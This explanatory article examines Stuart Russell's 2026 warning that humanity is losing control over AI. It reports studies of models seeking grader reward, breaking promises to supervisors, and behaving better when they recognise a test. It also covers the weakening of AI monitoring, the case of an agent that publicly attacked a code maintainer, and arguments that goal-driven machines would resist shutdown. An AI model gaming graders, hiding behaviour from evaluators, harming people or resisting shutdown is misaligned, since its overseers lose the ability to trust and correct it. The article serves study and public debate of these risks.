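# Stuart Russell's 2026 warning that humanity is losing control over AI

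## What Russell said in June 2026, and who he is

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard university textbook on artificial intelligence (AI). In June 2026 he told the German news magazine Der Spiegel that humanity is losing control over AI and may go extinct as a result. Summaries of the interview appeared on 7 June. *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026), a German news report, led with his statement about control, and osna.fm's *AI Apocalypse Warning* explained his argument at length in English. Der Spiegel publishes in German, so the English wording is osna.fm's and may not be Russell's own.

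### The interview

Russell began by saying that people are losing control of AI now and ignoring every warning signal, which he called insane. He said that even in Silicon Valley, developers do not know what goals their most advanced systems have or how those systems would pursue them. Osna.fm rendered his words as "We don't know what it 'thinks,'" and he added that nobody understands exactly how the systems work.

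Russell then turned to machines more capable than people. Once they exist, he said, humanity loses control over their direction. People would notice and try to switch the machines off, but Russell doubts the machines would let them. In his view, a system that detected the plan would have every incentive to resist and might even need to eliminate people to do so.

Russell also said that computers that anticipated a conflict with humanity could copy themselves in huge numbers and spread. To illustrate their power to persuade, he said that Hitler could speak into only one microphone at a time, while an AI system could talk with billions of people at once and influence five billion of them. They would act physically through semi-autonomous weapons, biological laboratories and millions of robots, all of which already exist. Russell thinks there is still time to prevent this. He wants immediate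 legislation and AI whose sole objective is to promote human interests. He also wants a pause, because the safeguards may take up to ten years to develop.

In the long run, he concluded, only three futures remain: completely safe AI, no AI, or extinction. Read literally, this list omits AI that is mostly safe but occasionally does serious damage, even though people live with other technologies on roughly those terms. It also omits a world in which machines are in charge and people survive under them. And by "no AI" he presumably doesn't mean abolishing every kind. In a January interview with the German business daily Handelsblatt (2026), Russell suggested that the most important AI result of recent years was the Nobel-winning work on protein folding, and he stressed that such specialised programs have little to do with human-level AI.

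The list makes better sense as a claim about time. Suppose advanced AI carries the same probability *p* of ending humanity in every year. The chance of surviving *n* years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, however small *p* is. At one per cent a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 37 per cent. Only a yearly risk of zero avoids this, and Russell told Handelsblatt that the acceptable risk is probably zero where extinction is at stake. This argument is a reconstruction, since osna.fm reported the three futures without the reasoning, and it works only if the yearly risk stays constant. If safety work halved the risk every year, starting from one per cent, the total risk over all time would stay below two per cent, and humanity would very likely survive alongside AI that was never completely safe.

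### The machines in question

Nearly all the systems Russell worries about run on neural networks. A neural network is a very large mathematical function made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a "weight", adds up the results along with one more adjustable number, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Its output is *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*), where the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is the added number. Developers run examples through the network and measure how far its output is from the output they want, and an algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. After enough repetitions the network does the task. The developers end up with billions of numbers that no person chose and that nobody can read as they would read a program. "These are not systems that we designed,"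 Russell told a summit in India in February 2026, according to NDTV's *We Are Losing Control*.

A modern language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word or word fragment. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Russell dates the first language model to 1913, when the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov published his counts of how vowels and consonants follow one another in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. Russell told Handelsblatt that nobody saw such models as a basis for intelligence; they were used to guess the next word, as a phone keyboard does. He described the newer "reasoning models" as combining a language model with classical algorithms that work through many possible steps of thought. Developers also train these models by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more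 likely when it earns a higher score.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps instead of only answering. Typically, a person sets a task and a language model writes the first step, such as a command to run or a web page to open. Software carries out that step and sends the result back to the model, which writes the next step. This loop can run for a long time without anyone watching.

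Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across practically all mental tasks. Russell's definition is slightly stricter. In *It's time to get rid of the CEO*, the English version of the Handelsblatt interview, he told Bomke (2026) that he means systems "at least equal to humans in every dimension". By that standard, a machine that outperforms every mathematician is still not AGI if it is worse than people at something else, so people using different definitions can disagree about whether the same system is AGI. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at practically everything that matters for achieving its goals.

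The control problem is the question of how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. It goes back at least to the mathematician Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that machines would "outstrip our feeble powers", a line that Russell quoted in India. Russell likes to compare people to chimpanzees, which have no say over their own existence because a more capable species makes the decisions. The comparison leaves out the one advantage people have over chimpanzees, which is that people build the more capable machines and have a chance to shape their goals.

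### Losing control now, and losing it later

Russell made two separate claims in the interview. The first is that humanity is in the process of losing control ("dabei" in the German report). He had put it the same way in English in February, when NDTV quoted him as saying, "We seem to be in the process, today, of losing control." The second is that a loss of control is highly probable if people go on developing superintelligence without aligning it with human interests, without understanding it and without guarantees of safety.

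The two claims need different evidence. The conditional claim could be true even if every AI system in use today behaved perfectly, because it concerns much more capable machines. Events can support or undermine the claim about the present, and Russell offered some evidence for it in India. An AI agent had submitted code to Matplotlib, a free charting library for the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code. Soon afterwards, an account linked to the agent published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping and scrutinizing his past contributions and personal details. Russell called this revenge and said that no human had told the system to do it.

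The story is unpleasant, but it falls well short of a loss of control in the strict sense, where people can no longer correct, redirect or stop a system, or decide what happens as a result of its actions. Other developers protested, and the account took the post down and promised to respect the project's norms. The case matters more as an example of an agent harming someone without being told to, but even that depends on what its owner had told it, which can't be determined from a blog post.

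Russell's other example was a website where AI systems post messages to one another. NDTV quoted him as saying that they were inventing a religion, complaining that humans watched them and proposing a language that people could not follow. This is weaker evidence, because language models learn from human writing, including a great deal of science fiction about conspiring machines, and can produce such messages without any plan behind them.

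Russell's warning that humanity is losing control is best read as a claim about where things are heading. He told Der Spiegel that there was time to act, so he does not think control is already gone. Gardels reported in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* that by August 2026 Russell was speaking of a gradual "loss-of-control transition".

At the start of the year, Russell also did not think that superintelligence was bound to arrive soon. He told Handelsblatt that reasoning models would probably not be enough for AGI and that the field needed new ideas. His "gut feeling" was a 25 per cent chance that the breakthroughs would come before the investment bubble burst, and a 75 per cent chance that the bubble would burst first. He thought it would be worse if the breakthroughs came first, because they would produce systems more powerful than people, with no way to control them.

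### From a textbook chapter to a pause letter

Russell studied at Oxford, earned his doctorate at Stanford and has taught at Berkeley since the 1980s. He wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig, and more than 1,500 universities use it, according to Bomke. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, a Berkeley research centre that works on AI safety, and in 2025 the Royal Society elected him a Fellow, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Stuart Russell*. He has also worked with the United Nations on a seismic monitoring system for the nuclear test-ban treaty, according to SCAI's *Stuart Russell* (2025). He knows the field from working in it, though that doesn't make him right about the future. He objects to the word "sceptic", and told Bomke that a person who makes sure reactors don't explode is not a sceptic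 about nuclear energy.

Russell says the first edition of the textbook came out in 1994; Carnegie Council (2020) gives 1995. The last chapter included the question "What if we succeed?" Air Mail's *The View from Here* describes him as presenting AI as both an opportunity and a threat since the 1990s, while hardly anyone listened. But Russell told Bomke that in those days he thought dangerous systems were very far off, and that researchers would find ways to prevent the risks once they became visible.

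His mind changed during a sabbatical in Paris from 2012 to 2014. The field still had no roadmap to AGI, but he could see that one might emerge, and he began to work on how people would stay in control if it did. He was campaigning against autonomous weapons too. Fortson describes *Slaughterbots*, the short film that Russell released in 2017 with the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, in which swarms of palm-sized drones hunt down student protesters and congressmen. That is a separate danger from the one in the Der Spiegel interview, because killer drones can be a catastrophe while doing exactly what their owners want. (Russell, Fortson notes, gives interviews only to journalists who agree not to illustrate them with a Terminator.)

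His book *Human Compatible* (2019) presented the argument about control to a general audience. In it he attacked what he calls the standard model of AI research, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and count it a success when the machine achieves it. The problem is that the objective can leave out things people care about. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. If a weak machine has a badly chosen objective, someone can turn it off and try again, but with a superintelligent machine people may not get a second attempt. Russell proposed building machines that start out uncertain about what people want.

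He repeated the case in the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures, which Prospect (2021) described as a confrontation with "the unknowability of the hyper-intelligent machine". The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought him a much larger audience. The following May, CNN (2023) introduced an interview with him by asking whether AI as capable as humans would "eventually take over the world".

In March 2023 Russell signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of more powerful AI systems. Sharma (2025) counts more than 1,000 experts among the signatories. Russell complained on a World Economic Forum podcast that people misread the letter as a ban on AI research. He saw it as a request for time to let regulation catch up, because the technology was moving fast and governments slowly. He also signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, that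 ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Heil names him among the statement's supporters in *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle*. In July he testified at a congressional hearing on AI oversight.

The pause Russell asked for in June 2026 is much bigger than the one proposed in the 2023 letter. The letter called for six months, which Russell interprets as time for the law to catch up. He now wants to wait for safeguards that may take a decade, so the science has to catch up as well.

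### The steps of the argument

As an argument, the warning comes to this:

1. Developers do not know what objectives their most capable systems have.
2. A sufficiently capable system would have reason to resist a shutdown, because it cannot achieve its objective once it is off.
3. Such a system could do harm on a vast scale, through persuasion, copies of itself, and access to weapons or laboratories.
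4. Companies will build systems of this kind before anyone knows how to control them, because a company that stops loses to its competitors.

The summaries of 7 June do not mention competition. Russell had stressed it in February, when Bove (2026) reported his warning in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*. The list also does not mention hatred of humanity, and the argument does not depend on it. The Jakarta Post's *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* (2026) quoted Russell on civilisation as "collateral damage" when AI systems take control.

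The steps depend on one another. An unknown objective may be harmless, so ignorance alone does not establish danger, and a machine that resists a shutdown but has no reach is a problem for few people besides its owner. Russell's remedies address different steps. A machine that was uncertain about what people want might accept a shutdown, in which case the second step would fail. A pause addresses the fourth step by binding all the competitors at once, but does not change the reasoning about machines.

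## Why developers cannot say what goals their systems have

Developers choose a system's training data, write the rules that score it and can inspect every weight in the finished network. They still cannot tell from these what the system's objective is, meaning what its behaviour is directed at. Training favours behaviour that scores well, and very different objectives can produce the same high-scoring behaviour. This problem applies at every stage of training and is the core of Russell's claim that developers do not know what objectives their systems have.

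### What each stage of training scores

Developers first train a language model to predict human text. If the model gave a probability of *p* to the word that came next, its penalty is −ln *p*, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50 per cent and 4.6 for 1 per cent. Training lowers the average penalty over an enormous quantity of text.

The penalty applies only to the model's word predictions. But people write with purposes, so a model that can track what a swindler wants will better predict the swindler's next sentence. By the end of training, the model can write like a swindler, a nurse or a robot in a novel, depending on the text that comes before. The penalty doesn't determine which of these the model will resemble when people use it.

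Developers then ask human raters to compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Because people cannot rate millions of answers, developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the usual formula puts the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). Reinforcement learning then makes answers with high scores more likely. The score is a prediction of what a rater would approve of, which is not the same as what is true or good for the rater. A flattering model scores the same as an honest one when raters like the honest answer, and higher when raters would rather hear that they are right.

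In the last stage, developers set tasks whose results software can check, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. In one common method, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem and a checker scores each one. Training then makes answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. This removes the raters' weakness for flattery, but the checker examines only the result, so a program that passes the tests without solving the problem gets the same score as one that solves it. Gardels, summarising Russell, writes that models trained on such "verified rewards" relentlessly pursue an objective and do whatever is necessary to get there. That may be so, but it does not establish which objective they pursue.

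Researchers disagree about how deeply reinforcement learning changes a model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) presents experiments in which the internal changes were small and gradual, and mostly affected how the model formatted its answers. Directly adjusting those formatting features recovered around 80 per cent of the improvement from reinforcement learning. On this view, reinforcement learning mainly draws out what the model had already learned from human text. Other researchers have found that long training can extend what a model can work out. If the first view is right, much of any objective a model has comes from the prediction stage, when nobody was trying to give it one.

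Reinforcement learning can also spread traits that nobody scored. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes a population. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average is Cov(*s*, *z*)/*s̄*, where *z* measures the trait in each answer, *s* measures how strongly training favours that answer, and *s̄* is the average of *s*. The trait grows whenever it is more pronounced in the answers that training favours, even if it isn't the reason they are favoured. Suppose half of a model's answers sound overconfident, and each round of training weights those answers by 1.1 and the rest by 0.9. The overconfident share rises to 55 per cent after one round and 88 per cent after ten. When Soubki and colleagues trained language models by reinforcement learning, the equation's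 estimates closely tracked the changes in the traits they measured.

### King Midas and the coin

Russell's King Midas problem is a mistake in the objective that people write down. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners and used the game's points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course, as its reward. The program found a lagoon where its boat could circle indefinitely, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

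A small omission from an objective can do great damage because an optimiser will sacrifice whatever is left out if doing so improves its score. For example, if a planner divides 100 units of money between production and safety, and its objective counts only production, it will spend nothing on safety. Russell argues more generally that a machine optimising some of the things people care about will often push the rest to extremes.

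The system can also learn a different objective from the one its makers specified. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right, and when researchers moved the coin, the program ran past it. The developers had rewarded exactly what they wanted, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned identical scores in every training level, so the scores gave the program no reason to learn one rather than the other. Similarly, a medical program for spotting pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken the picture.

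Russell usually illustrates his case with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, but his statement in Der Spiegel depends on the example of the game agent that learned to go right instead of to get the coin. If specification were the only difficulty, developers would know exactly what goals their systems had, because they would have written them, and would only be wrong about whether those goals were wise. They don't know the goals because a system can learn something other than what it was supposed to learn. A better-written reward does not prevent that. Developers can add levels with the coin in other places, but they have to think of the difference first, and a language model can depart from their intentions in far more ways than the game agent can.

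### When the score becomes the target

A model can learn to aim at the score itself, which Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research, call reward-seeking. They use "grader" for the automated process that scores a model's outputs. A model that has learned enough about its own training can aim at whatever the grader rewards instead of what the developers wanted the grader to measure. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows its developers' intentions for as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

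Their experiment pulls the two apart. They used a language model to write thousands of fictitious documents, among them memos, news articles and academic papers, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of the model under study on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks. For a feature such as double quotation marks, the measure is

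logit *R*₁ − logit *R*₂,

where *R*₁ is how often the feature appears when the grader supposedly wants it and the users don't, *R*₂ is how often it appears when the preferences are reversed, and logit *R* is ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)). A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers chose trivial points of style because neither option is correct. They planted the information through training because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test.

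They first tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please. They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies favored the grader more than earlier ones did, on average. The results of conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little.

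Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. The late copy broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent if they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier copy the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training. In a separate experiment, they applied their method to versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, that others had trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

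This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model an objective its developers did not choose. It is weaker evidence about the models people use, because the copies of o3 had no safety training and the tasks involved programming, where signs of a grader are common. The trend also varied across sets of tasks.

The experiment also does not fully identify the objective. A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or because approval protects some other aim, for instance by making developers less likely to retrain the model. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition does not separate these cases, although the model would behave differently in each once no grader was present. More training may not help much, because a model that correctly anticipates what the grader will reward gets full marks, which leaves the training process nothing to penalise.

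### Models that recognise a test

To find out what goal a system has, developers can put it in a situation where the possible goals would lead to different actions, and watch what it does. This works less well if the model can tell that someone is watching. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, has become very common. When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5.2, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, before its release, in 96 per cent of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

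Anthropic's own audits give a closer measure of how often a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than just considering it. In these audits, an investigator examines the model's internal activity and a judge scores the findings. The judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the online forum LessWrong, reports these figures and criticises Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, nobody outside the company can tell whether its test results are slightly too favourable or badly misleading.

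A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong author, peralice (2026), gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illicit shortcut, which the model took in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 per cent against 53). Peralice calls the result very tentative because the work took a couple of days and covers a single environment. If the result holds more widely, developers whose tests are easy to recognise will see much less of this behaviour than their users do.

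Developers cannot reliably learn a model's goals by asking it, because what it says can differ from what it does. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often went ahead with simulated attacks in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states, "Alignment is not solved". Developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, so they depend on monitors, often other AI models, that review an agent's actions and written reasoning. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

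Anthropic is more confident about its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" as very unlikely, meaning a seriously wrong objective that operates across many situations and that the company has missed. The four supporting claims have weaker ratings. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experience with adversarially designed training and a review of the training Anthropic used each make it "somewhat unlikely". Together, these claims can justify a stronger rating, provided that they don't all fail at once. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could undermine at least two of them, the assessment and the experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it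 believes.

### What researchers can read inside a model

If behaviour can mislead, developers might look inside the network instead. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, has made unusually good progress this autumn. For years researchers thought they could learn little from single neurons, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that fired for cats' faces and also for car fronts. The usual explanation was "superposition", the idea that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated ones.

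In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that the field had misread its evidence. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of neurons had one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could make sense of only about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure. Much of what had looked like a neuron mixing separate jobs turned out to be one job that had grown. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

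Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar result by a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a small Llama model adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that each fact is spread over many neurons, most of which represent something related to it.

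The new descriptions also have some predictive power. In Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model only a written description of a neuron. The judge could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Switching off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activity at each step increased the studied model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, so researchers can ignore most of the activity at any given step.

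That last result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured 23 models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word, but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. These results do not refute the claim that each neuron has a readable job, but they do mean that there is more to read in larger models, and the largest models are the ones that worry Russell.

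Even if developers could correctly label every neuron, they would still be far from knowing the system's objective. A label describes when one neuron fires, while an objective concerns how the whole system chooses between actions, including in situations that have not come up yet. To get from labels to an objective, researchers would have to trace how thousands of neurons combine over the many steps of a task, then show that the same arrangement governs the model's choices elsewhere. Finding a neuron for "grader" in o3 would provide very little evidence about its objective, because a model needs the concept of a grader just to answer questions about graders.

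The work that comes closest to identifying a system's goals examines groups of neurons. Højmark and colleagues describe tests in which Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes training tasks that are easy to cheat on from those that are hard to cheat on. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation was partly driving its behaviour. In another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the model had written nothing about grading. These findings show part of what drives a system, but in each case the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

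Auditors have also had some success without knowing in advance what to look for. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that examining neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that other researchers had deliberately trained into models. Their approach compares each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original. A new frontier model may have no such original, because an unwanted objective could arise gradually during the same training that makes the model useful, as seems to have happened in o3.

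### Whether there is a goal to find

Everything so far assumes that a model has an objective, but one could object that current models have no stable goals. A language model behaves like a patient tutor under one set of instructions and like a cartoon villain under another, and on this view its "goal" is only whatever the text it is given suggests. This is plausible because the prediction stage trains a model to continue anybody's writing, and because reinforcement learning has been found to alter little inside the model. Højmark and colleagues themselves treat reward-seeking as a tendency that a model shows in certain kinds of situation, and warn against reading it as a fixed trait of the whole system.

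The objection is probably right about much present behaviour, but the o3 results count against its strongest form. In those results, a preference for the grader's side grew over a training run and appeared across 14 sets of tasks, so it is more stable than a temporary effect of the prompt.

If models really have no stable goals, Russell's claim needs rewording, because developers can hardly be ignorant of something that does not exist. His argument about shutdown would also be much weaker for today's systems, since they would have no lasting goal to protect. But developers still could not say what a system will do in a new situation, and good behaviour in one test would be even weaker evidence of good behaviour in the next. If a system takes its goals from its surroundings, whoever controls those surroundings can also influence its goals. For an agent that browses the web, that includes anyone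 who writes the pages it opens.

A goal does not have to be permanent to matter. An agent that works on one task for a day has a goal for that day and can do harm in pursuing it. Customers want agents that keep to long tasks, so developers have a strong commercial reason to train for the persistence that, according to the objection, their systems lack.

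## Why a machine with a goal would resist being switched off

Suppose a robot's only objective is to fetch a cup of coffee. If someone switches it off on the way to the kitchen, no coffee arrives. A robot that can foresee this and can interfere with its switch has a reason to stop people from switching it off. As Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Nobody has to give the robot a wish to live. In Scientific American, he called self-preservation a logical consequence of having a purpose, and wrote that the robot might disable its switch or even kill anyone who could get in its way.

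Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps with many other goals, as people pursue money. The general argument comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro, which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and guard their goals against change. He called these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

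His usual example was a chess robot. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) points out that a robot built to win as many games as possible wins none while unplugged, so it will rank being unplugged very low and try to prevent it. This weakens roboticists' common reassurance to nervous onlookers that they can always unplug the machine. The wider idea is that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave it its usual name, instrumental convergence.

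### What the switch costs the agent

A small calculation shows how strong the incentive can be. An agent earns 1 point at every step while it is running. It discounts the future, so each step counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before. At every step there is also a 1 per cent chance that someone switches it off for good. The agent is still running after *t* steps with probability 0.99ᵗ, and a point earned then is worth 0.99ᵗ today. Since 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, its expected total is

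1 + 0.9801 + 0.9801² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9801) ≈ 50.25.

If the agent disables the switch, the total rises to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An agent that maximises its total would therefore give up almost 50 points to disable it.

For a discount factor γ and a shutdown chance *q* per step, disabling the switch is worth 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − *q*)) points. This value depends heavily on how much weight the agent gives to future points. With the same 1 per cent risk, disabling the switch is worth only 0.02 points to an agent with γ = 0.5, which gives little weight to anything beyond the next few steps, but about 909 points to an agent with γ = 0.999.

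In the example, the agent earns no points while it is off, and tampering with the switch carries no direct penalty. If the objective included a 50-point penalty for tampering, the original agent would leave the switch alone, but the agent with γ = 0.999 would still disable it.

### Counting reward functions

That calculation covers one way of scoring an agent. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what holds across many. They worked with Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions, and a reward function *R* gives each state a number. An optimal agent collects as much reward as the environment allows. They defined the power of a state *s* as

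POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where *V*\*(*s*) is the most discounted reward an agent can collect starting from *s*, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, being permanently off has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move for good to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random draws.

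Their result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Take any reward function and rearrange, in every possible way, which state gets which reward. If the agent could also settle permanently in some state other than "off", then

*N*(on) ≥ *N*(off),

where *N*(on) is the number of rearrangements in which only avoiding shutdown is optimal, and *N*(off) is the number in which only shutting down is. For example, suppose an agent can settle in any of five states, one of which is "off", and each has a different reward. There are 120 ways to arrange the five rewards. "Off" gets the highest reward in 24 of them, so an optimal agent avoids shutdown in the other 96.

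People sometimes overstate Turner and colleagues' results. The researchers only conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, and they state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They also constructed an environment in which the move that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of random reward functions.

The theorem also does not directly describe trained networks. Its agents are optimal and can see the whole state of their world, while trained networks are rarely optimal and usually see only part of it. The theorem's agents maximise *R* by definition, but a trained network may aim at something else, as the agent in the coin game did.

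The counting itself is harder to defend because it treats every rearrangement of the rewards equally, and developers don't choose rewards at random. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't mean the person nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more rearrangements that favor crime, but it doesn't make the person any more likely to commit one.

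Thorstad, a philosopher, also proposes replacing the "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same counting, most reward functions would now favour Dreamland. Either this gives engineers an easy way to retire dangerous machines, or a sensible agent would regard the Dreamland states as much the same. The second is surely right, so the number of available states is of little use in predicting what the agent will do.

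In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to extend the theorem to trained agents. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have made it perform optimally in training. In a new situation, each function that favours shutdown then has an equally likely counterpart that makes a patient agent stay on. Thorstad replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that networks do not start afresh in new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino one. He is right that the equal odds are implausible, but the coin game agent's failure did not depend on that assumption. Counting reward functions cannot establish how a network will behave around an off switch, because that depends on what the network learned in training.

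### LeCun and the brakes

The best-known objection to the coffee argument came from Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, who told the BBC that robots would not have human drives such as self-preservation because nobody would build those drives into them. Russell called this "simply and mathematically false". The two debated the question in a public Facebook thread in 2019, after LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote in an article that intelligence no more produces a drive for domination than horns do. The thread is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

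Russell answered with a Markov decision process in which the agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The optimal plan includes pressing the button, even though Russell had put in no hatred, love of power or survival instinct.

LeCun did not dispute the mathematics, but he said it would matter only if people clever enough to build superintelligent machines were stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He wrote that cars without brakes would kill people too, but nobody has to build them. He added that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, and that designers can add new terms to an objective when they see bad behaviour. He also argued that a second machine built solely to neutralise the first would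 win, and he thought instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than hardwired ones.

Zador doubted that killing the human would often be the best plan. He argued that people retaliate, and that a robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation could instead put a force field around its switch. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

Russell argued that companies leave the brakes off all the time. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell took this as proof that the company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun thought the story unremarkable, since side effects had appeared and the company had corrected them. Facebook could do so because its software couldn't stop engineers from changing the objective. The example doesn't settle much, because the dispute is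 over whether people could still do this with a far more capable machine.

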